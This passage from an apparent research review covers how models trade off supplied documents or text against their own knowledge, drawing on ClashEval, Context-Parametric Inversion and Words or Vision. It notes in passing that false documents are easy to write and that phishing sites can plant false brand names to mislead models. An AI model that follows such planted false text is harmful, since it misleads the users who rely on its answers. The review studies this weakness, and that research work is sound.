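In Context-DPO's training pairs, the preferred answer is always the one from the document. A model can lower its loss by favouring that answer without considering whether the document is plausible, and nothing in the data penalizes it for accepting a 300 mg dose. The models trained only on reversed game rules had the same problem, and they got worse at applying the usual rules.

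Adding an equal number of pairs in which the document is wrong and the remembered answer is preferred would block this shortcut, much as mirrored image pairs block text-only shortcuts. But the model would also need a way to tell the two kinds of pair apart, such as the document's source, the claim's plausibility or a second document that disagrees. If the errors were undetectable, the model could learn only how often documents are wrong, not which ones to distrust.

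Some researchers do aim for this kind of judgement. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) describes work on "situated faithfulness", which means trusting a document when warranted.

### Ordinary training can make models use documents less

Most chat models go through instruction tuning, in which they learn from examples of requests and good responses. Many of the requests include a text to use, so this training should teach models to rely on the text they are given. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that models do rely on it more at first, but that further tuning partly reverses the gain.

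They tuned three open models on three common datasets and tested them during training with texts that contradicted what the models knew. One test used false biographies of real people, and another passages about invented world events. In a third, the models had to give a famous saying an unusual ending, such as "heavy" instead of "fonder" after "Absence makes the heart grow".

Llama 2 7B initially followed the supplied text about 30% of the time. This rose to 60% early in tuning and then fell to around 35%, while the model's scores on standard benchmarks, including a reading comprehension test, kept improving. A developer who watched only those scores would have missed the decline.

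Goyal and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing the training examples into those where the model needs the text to answer and those where it could also answer from memory. Suppose a text mentions that Emmy loved playing the violin, and the question is which instrument Emmy played. The model has no stored facts about Emmy, so it needs the text. If the text is about Einstein instead, the model can answer from either source.

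Early in training, the model makes large errors on questions like the one about Emmy, and correcting them teaches it to use the text. Once it answers those well, most of the remaining error comes from questions like the one about Einstein. The model can reduce this error by drawing on memory, which shifts it away from the text. Ordinary photographs cause the same problem in visual question answering.

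Goyal and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations for the decline. It remained when they removed facts that appeared in both the training data and the tests. It also remained when they trained only on examples that came with a text, so a shortage of such examples was not the cause.

Adding altered documents to the training data helped only with similar tasks. Training on questions about passages with swapped names improved the model's performance on such questions, but not on other conflicts, such as the unusual endings to sayings. This is some of the clearest evidence that gains from training against a prior can fail to transfer even between text tasks. It also limits what we can conclude from the success on Natural Questions, since that test used passages with swapped names too.

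The format of the prompt may also matter. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, found that tuned models became worse at using supplied text when the prompt had the standard chat format. They attribute this to the models learning to give less weight to the user's part of the prompt, because few training examples depended on information there.

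Training can also affect which documents a model uses. *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein, 2026) followed four models through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning made the models more likely to use texts that were long, fluent and similar to the question. The later stages strengthened or weakened these preferences, depending on the training data. A false text can have all three features, and anyone who wants to mislead a model can easily write one.

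### Giving up a correct belief

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how often models abandon a correct answer for a wrong document. They wrote 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. Each model answered from memory, then again with a document containing the relevant fact. The researchers left that fact correct in some documents and altered it in others, with changes that ranged from slight to absurd.

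| Model | Accepts a wrong document when its own answer was right (%) | Accepts a correct document when its own answer was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0 | 86.0 |
| Llama 3 | 52.9 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 84.1 |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted correct documents equally often, but GPT-4o accepted nearly twice as many wrong ones. So Claude Opus was better at telling correct documents from wrong ones, not just less likely to accept documents in general. All six models are from 2024 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

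The paper also gives GPT-4o a "context bias" of 30.4%, exactly half the figure in the table. The other models' figures are also halved, apparently because the second calculation divides by the total of both kinds of case.

The models did take plausibility into account. When Wu and colleagues asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory, while the reference answer was 30 mg. It kept its own answer when documents gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, and accepted the documents that gave 30 mg. But it still accepted 45 mg, which is 50% too high.

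The models also followed documents less when they were more confident in their own answers, as Bayes' rule requires. But going from no confidence to complete confidence would make a model only 10 to 45 percentage points less likely to follow the document, depending on the subject.

GPT-4o accepted 61% of the wrong documents in ClashEval but only 12% of the passages with one false fact in Bi and colleagues' test. Confidence may help explain the difference. Bi and colleagues chose well-known subjects, whereas many of ClashEval's questions were obscure, and GPT-4o answered fewer than half of them correctly from memory. It should resist a false claim more strongly when it has better reason to be sure of its own answer. Bi and colleagues count this resistance as a failure to follow the context, but resisting is often right when the question is about the real world. The two tests also differ in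 their prompts and scoring, so confidence probably isn't the whole explanation.

Prompts can change how much a model defers to documents. Wu and colleagues compared an instruction to follow the document strictly with one to use reasonable judgement. When told to use judgement, GPT-4 followed documents less often, and its confidence had more influence on its choice.

Correcting the model's answers after it produced them also worked. The researchers compared the model's confidence in its answers with and without the document, adjusted for its usually higher confidence with one, and kept the answer that ranked higher. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. With the correction, it accepted wrong documents about two-thirds less often, but it kept a wrong answer despite a correct document four times as often.

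On these figures, this trade reduces errors only if the document is wrong in more than about a quarter of conflicts. ClashEval has a far higher proportion of false documents than most real collections, so the correction could make a system with reliable documents less accurate.

### False text beside a clear image

A vision-language model can often check a text against the picture it comes with. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, tested whether ten such models do so. The tests used everyday photographs from VQA v2, scanned documents, mathematical problems with figures, and screenshots of web pages. Each question came with a text that supported the right answer, supported a wrong one or was irrelevant. A note warned the model that the text might contain errors.

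Most of the open models relied heavily on the false text. On VQA v2 questions, it lowered accuracy from 79.5% to 28.7% for LLaVA-NeXT 7B and from 85.5% to 50.8% for Qwen2-VL 7B. GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 78.4% to 70.8%, and Claude Sonnet's did not fall. Telling the models to focus on the image helped only a little.

This matters for security because a phishing site can plant a false brand name in its code. In the screenshot task, models had to identify a website's brand from its appearance and underlying code, and false names cut Molmo 7B's accuracy from 87.4% to 41.4%.

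As with ClashEval, the models' answers depended somewhat on the strength of the evidence. The models favoured the text more when their confidence was high given the text alone and low given the image alone. But a clearly written text can produce high confidence even when it is false, so this confidence is a poor guide to whether the text is true.

Deng and colleagues then trained two of the models on just 1,000 examples, including equal numbers of questions with no added text, correct text, false text and irrelevant text, plus some text-only tasks.

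| Accuracy on VQA v2 (%) | No added text | Correct text | False text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B, before | 79.5 | 92.3 | 28.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B, after | 77.5 | 87.6 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, before | 85.5 | 92.8 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, after | 84.2 | 87.0 | 82.7 |

LLaVA-NeXT seems to have learned to distinguish correct text from false. Correct text still raised its accuracy by 10 points, compared with 13 before training, while the harm from false text fell from 51 points to 6. Qwen2-VL came closer to ignoring the text. The harm from false text nearly disappeared, but the benefit of correct text also shrank, from 7 points to 3.

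The results outside the training data were mixed. Averaged over correct, false and irrelevant text, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy rose by 26 points on the web pages, five on the scanned documents and less than one on the mathematical problems. Qwen2-VL gained between three and eight points on each.

The mix of examples mattered because, without the text-only tasks, the models could start rejecting text indiscriminately. But even in the full mix, the picture always supports the right answer, so a model could do well by trusting the picture whenever it disagrees with the text. That model would fail when the picture is blurred and the text is reliable.

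### Imitating a Bayesian reasoner

Training can also target how models weigh evidence. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models recommend flights to simulated users whose preferences the models had to infer. In each of five rounds, the model chose one of three flights and then learned which one the user preferred. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price.

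An ideal solution is easy to calculate. A simple program starts with all 624 possible sets of preferences equally likely and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule after each choice. After five rounds, this program predicted the user's choice 81% of the time. Most language models barely improved after the first round, and the three that the researchers went on to train scored about 37%, only slightly better than guessing.

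Qiu and colleagues trained two versions of each of these three models, which had seven to nine billion parameters. One version imitated an "oracle" that always recommended the flight the user wanted, and the other imitated the Bayesian program, including its mistakes. The models had no training on hotels or shopping. The table shows average accuracy after the final round.

| Training | Flights (%) | Hotels (%) | Web shopping (%) |
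|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 38 | 52 |
| Imitating the oracle | 59 | 52 | 63 |
| Imitating the Bayesian program | 73 | 63 | 71 |

Imitating the program's guesses worked better than imitating the oracle's perfect answers, probably because the oracle uses information the model does not have. In the first round, nothing indicates what the user wants, yet the oracle picks the right flight. The program's choices depend only on the evidence so far, so a model can learn from them how that evidence should affect its answer.

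The same idea could apply to documents. The training answer would be what a careful reasoner would conclude from the available evidence, even when that answer later proves wrong. Context-DPO instead always treats the document's answer as correct.

There is also more direct evidence that the models learned to weigh what they saw. If two flights differ only in price, for example, the user's choice shows clearly whether price matters, while other choices reveal less. The original Gemma model did not respond to how much a choice revealed, but the trained versions did, especially the one that had imitated the Bayesian program.

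The transfer to web shopping is impressive because the products were real and had long descriptions. But in all three tasks, the model infers someone's preferences from a series of choices. Those choices never misled it in training, so it was never trained to distrust a source. The tests also did not include documents or images that contradict known facts.

Another limit appeared in tests with 500 people, whose choices often didn't match the preferences they had stated. Accuracy fell for all the models. Only the trained models improved from round to round, but the originals started well because most people want similar things, such as cheap flights, which a model can predict from general knowledge. The models trained with the Bayesian program clearly outperformed the originals only in some model families. The program had treated every set of preferences as equally likely, so nothing in the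 training favoured keeping a useful prior.

It is still poorly understood how reinforcement learning affects the way models weigh evidence against their priors. According to *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), earlier studies of knowledge conflicts did not control how strong the prior was or compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning. In the paper's own experiments, contrary evidence overrode rules that a model had seen often in training more easily than less familiar ones, the opposite of what earlier work suggested.

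### From documents to images

In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a habit learned from documents carries over to images. They tuned three language models on examples with relevant documents, and copies of those models on examples without them. They then turned all six into vision-language models using the same image training.

As intended, the models trained with documents did better on questions whose documents contradicted common knowledge, averaging 73% accuracy compared with 58% for the others. They also attended more to the documents, but did worse on factual questions when they had no document.

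The table shows results on AMBER, the benchmark of image descriptions and yes/no questions, after the image training. The F1 score covers the yes/no questions.

| Language model, trained without → with documents | F1 score | Mentions that are wrong (%) | Objects covered (%) | Descriptions with any hallucination (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 65.0 → 71.4 | 9.3 → 7.3 | 47.8 → 48.0 | 38.8 → 30.5 |
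| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.5 → 71.7 | 9.1 → 8.6 | 53.8 → 54.6 | 39.8 → 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.8 → 72.3 | 8.5 → 7.2 | 49.1 → 52.9 | 34.4 → 40.2 |

In all three cases, the descriptions got a smaller share of the objects they mentioned wrong and covered slightly more of the picture. This is encouraging, because caution alone would have lowered coverage. But in two of the three, more descriptions contained at least one hallucination. The paper's table marks a higher figure on this measure as better, but AMBER's measure counts errors, so lower is better. Longer descriptions could explain the increase, since each additional object is another chance to make a mistake.

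Lee and colleagues conclude that the habit of relying on supplied evidence transfers from text to images. That is a reasonable reading of most of their results, which are the best evidence so far for transfer between forms of evidence. But the benchmarks used ordinary pictures, so they don't show whether the models would count five legs on a dog pictured with five. The results also don't show better judgement, because a model that had learned to follow any input would improve in the same way. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the documents were reliable and relevant.

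Researchers could train a model to count extra legs, then test it on both true and false documents. This would show whether the habit of deferring to evidence also transfers from counting to reading documents.

Lee and colleagues' practical suggestion also depends on reliable documents. They found that keeping two models, one trained with documents and one without, worked slightly better than training a single model on both kinds of example. Whenever a document is present, their system sends the question to the model trained with documents, without checking whether the document is reliable. A false document therefore goes to the model that is more likely to follow it.
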